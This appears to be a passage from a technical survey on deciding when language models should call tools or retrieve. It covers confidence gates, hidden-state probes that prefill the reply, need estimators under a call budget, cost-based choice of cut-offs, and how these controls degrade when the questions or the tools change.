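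*CGES* (2025) reduces the number of runs by stopping once the answers so far give enough confidence. It beat other sampling methods on GSM8K, where token probabilities predicted correctness well, but only matched majority voting on GPQA's difficult science questions, where they didn't.

Deciding whether to retrieve can also take more computation than it saves. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) reports results for the classifier by Jeong and colleagues with Llama 3.1-8B. On Natural Questions, the classifier cut retrievals from 1.00 to 0.98 per question with no change in accuracy, but it doubled the number of model runs. It helped more on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it allowed several retrievals per question. Accuracy there was 45.4%, compared with 37.4% for one retrieval, with an average of 2.64 retrievals and 5.2 model runs per question.

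A model can be confident in a tool call that isn't useful. *SPORK* (2026) predicts which tool Qwen3-32B will call before the model has finished reasoning. On GAIA, the average probability of the predicted tool name was 0.90 when the prediction was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. On another benchmark, with reasoning off, the average was about 0.98 in both cases, so no threshold could have separated right predictions from wrong ones. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that a model can be overconfident about whether to call a tool and underconfident about its final answer, or the reverse. Correcting one may therefore make the other worse.

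### Steering the model with a probe

Sun and colleagues' method, Probe-and-Prefill, uses the probes described earlier to influence the model's choice. It has three steps.

1. The model processes the prompt as usual, and the software copies the hidden states at the last token.
2. The probe converts them into a score for need, which the software compares with a threshold.
3. The software writes the first sentence of the model's reply. Below the threshold, the sentence says that the model can solve the task directly. Above it, the sentence says that the model needs a tool. The model then continues from there.

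The probe adds less than a millisecond. With a threshold of 0.5, the six models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. The next table gives the changes for each model, compared with a neutral prompt.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral prompt (%) | Change with "use sparingly" | Change with probe | Calls removed by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2 | −18.0 | +0.1 | 21% |
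| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 89.2 | −18.5 | −0.7 | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7 | −16.3 | −1.3 | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1 | −0.8 | −4.0 | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | +2.0 | −9.8 | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | +1.1 | +5.2 | 34% |

The method clearly works for the three smaller Qwen models, but a prompt does better for Llama-3.1-8B. Sun and colleagues also tried a stricter version that starts the reply with the opening of a tool call or a final answer, so that the model can't ignore the probe. With a threshold of 0.3, this gave 77.9% accuracy with 2,969 calls, while a prompt asking the model to use tools sparingly gave 81.4% with 2,868.

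Llama-3.3-70B's gain probably has little to do with the probe. Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 changes which sentence many tasks receive, yet the model's accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% and its tool calls barely changed. Starting the reply with any such sentence seems to have mattered more than which one it was.

Sun and colleagues also tested other signals with the same opening sentences, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The table compares them at nearly equal numbers of calls.

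| Signal | Accuracy (%) | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral prompt) | 89.2 | 0.94 |
| Probe | 90.4 | 0.76 |
| Model's yes-or-no answer on whether it can solve the task alone | 87.1 | 0.76 |
| Probability that the first token begins a call | 85.6 | 0.76 |

The model also rated its confidence from 0 to 100, but so many tasks received the same rating that three different cut-offs gave identical results, which makes this signal hard to adjust. Retraining the model on its own successful attempts at the 900 tasks used to train the probe raised accuracy to 91.3% but didn't reduce tool calls.

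Sun and colleagues also tested Probe-and-Prefill on six sets of factual questions, using the search system Search-o1. The largest reduction was on 2WikiMultihopQA, where searches fell by 56%, from 670 to 297 on 250 questions, and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. On Natural Questions, searches fell by only 6% and accuracy dropped by 2.8 points.

Changing the prompt could have saved nearly as many searches as the probe. Telling the model that tool use was mandatory cut its searches on 2WikiMultihopQA to 312, with 36.0% accuracy. On HotpotQA, the same instruction cut searches from 802 to 367 with no change in accuracy, while the probe cut them to 404 and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. Since tool use was mandatory, the saving must have come from stopping repeated searches for the same question rather than from skipping unnecessary searches. Some of the probe's saving may have the same cause.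 Sun and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each question set from the test results, which favours the probe.

### Spending a limited number of calls

Wu and colleagues used hidden states to decide which questions should get tool calls when the total number of calls is limited. Their need estimator, the small classifier described earlier, scores each question, and the software allows calls on the highest-scoring questions, up to the limit. They compared this with keeping the first calls the model chose to make.

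Choosing at random which questions to search for is a useful third comparison. If a model scores s₀ without search and s₁ with it, searching for a random fraction f of the questions gives an average score of s₀ + f(s₁ − s₀). The table shows scores on the entity task when the model could search for at most 40% of the entities.

| Model | Random 40% | Model's own choices | Need estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
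| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Qwen3-30B-IT, Gemma3-27B and Llama-3.2-3B made choices about as good as random ones, and the estimator's were better by 0.03 to 0.04. Mistral improved only because it searched at all, since its estimator did no better than random choice. With a limit of 20%, GPT-OSS-120B's own choices scored 0.68, compared with 0.66 for the estimator's. With a limit of 80%, the estimator's advantage was 0.03 or less for four of the six models, because there was little left to choose.

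The estimator does badly when a model needs help that the tool can't give. On GSM-Hard, Mistral scored 0.51 when it chose for itself and used the calculator on 5% of problems. With the estimator choosing, its score fell to 0.48 when calculator use was limited to 20% of problems, and to 0.43 when the limit was 40% or 80%. Mistral uses the calculator so badly that its score nearly halves when it is forced to use it on every problem. A good estimate of need therefore lowers its score by sending more problems to the calculator. Similarly, on real users' questions, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.57 to 0.53 with a 40% limit on searches, and to 0.50 when it could search whenever the estimator predicted a need.

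An estimator of utility should avoid this, but Wu and colleagues' version barely helped because a question alone doesn't show what the tool will return. They tried adding a description of the tool to the estimator's input, but that description is the same for every question, so by itself it can't show which searches will fail. For Qwen3-30B-IT on the BFCL questions, adding the description cut the share of questions searched from 94% to 5%, and the score fell from 0.74 to 0.34.

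Wu and colleagues also retrained Jeong and colleagues' classifier, which uses only the text of the question, to predict whether each model needed a search. With about 350 searches each, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.78 with the hidden-state estimator and 0.71 with the text classifier. Random choice would give about the same score as the text classifier. This suggests that hidden states carry information that is hard to get from the text. But the classifier was trained on only about 400 entities in each round, so a better-trained one might close the gap.

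### Choosing a cut-off

A need score becomes a decision only once someone sets a cut-off, and the right one depends on prices. Suppose ten questions have the following estimated chances of a wrong answer without a search:

0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95.

A search costs 5 cents and leaves a 0.10 chance of a wrong answer on every question. A wrong answer costs 25 cents. Answering directly has an expected cost of 25n cents, where n is the estimated chance that the direct answer is wrong. Searching has an expected cost of 5 + 0.10 × 25 = 7.5 cents. Searching is cheaper when n is above 7.5 / 25 = 0.30, so the model should search for the last four questions.

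If a wrong answer costs ten times as much, $2.50, searching has an expected cost of 5 + 0.10 × 250 = 30 cents, and the cut-off falls to 30 / 250 = 0.12. The model should then search on seven questions instead of four. The table gives the total expected cost of each rule.

| Rule | Wrong answer costs $0.25 | Wrong answer costs $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | $0.88 | $8.75 |
| Always search | $0.75 | $3.00 |
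| Search above 0.30 | $0.49 | $3.08 |
| Search above 0.12 | $0.56 | $2.48 |

A developer who kept the old cut-off after the stakes rose would do worse overall than one who searched every time. The cut-off never falls below 0.10, however serious errors become, because searching on easier questions would add more errors than it removed.

These calculations need true probabilities, but controllers often produce scores that aren't. Only 5.5% of the training examples for one version of ToolGate were calls worth making, and the training gave these the same total weight as the calls not worth making. If the classifier is otherwise accurate, a score of 0.5 then means that a call has about a 5.5% chance of being worth making. Developers can avoid the problem by trying several cut-offs on labelled questions and comparing the total costs.

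In Sun and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, raising the threshold for calling a tool from 0.3 to 0.5 saved 0.177 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, or about 11 points per call saved. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered accuracy by about 29 points per call saved. Of the five thresholds they tested, 0.5 is the best only if a call costs between 11% and 29% as much as a wrong answer. If a search costs half a cent, a wrong answer would have to cost between about 2 and 5 cents. If errors cost more than that, a lower threshold is better, but it saves fewer calls.

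### When the questions or the tool change

Each control depends on conditions that can change after a developer sets it up.

| Control | What it requires | If the questions change | If the tool changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Test runs to check its effect | The effect can reverse, as it did for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on chained tasks | Statements about price or reliability may become false |
| ToolGate | Control of the software that runs tools, and logged runs with known answers | Accuracy held up on new image questions | The gate has no record of how the new tool performs |
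| Confidence gate | Token probabilities or repeated runs, and labelled questions to set the threshold | Confidence may stop tracking correctness, as on GPQA | The threshold needs resetting |
| Need probe | Open weights and labelled runs without the tool | Predictions weaken on unfamiliar questions | Scores remain valid, but the cut-off needs resetting |
| Utility estimator | Open weights and runs with and without the tool | Little evidence | The labels are out of date |

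A need probe's cut-off depends on the tool, as the ten questions show. If the search engine gets worse and leaves a 0.30 chance of error instead of 0.10, the right cut-off rises from 0.12 to 0.32 when a wrong answer costs $2.50. The model should then search for four questions instead of seven, even though the need estimates haven't changed. With the old cut-off, the total expected cost would be $5.98 instead of $5.08.

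A developer who replaces the model has to collect new labels and train a new probe, because the numbers in the new model's hidden states have different meanings. ToolGate uses only text, so it would still run, but the new model may propose different calls and use the results better or worse.

A controller can also stop working without anyone noticing, because a call it wrongly blocks is as hard to detect as one the model fails to make. The remedy is again to run a random sample of questions both with and without the tool, whatever the controller recommends. At 10,000 questions a day, a 1% sample gives 100 paired results daily, which is enough to notice a large change within days. Rare but serious errors would take much longer to find.
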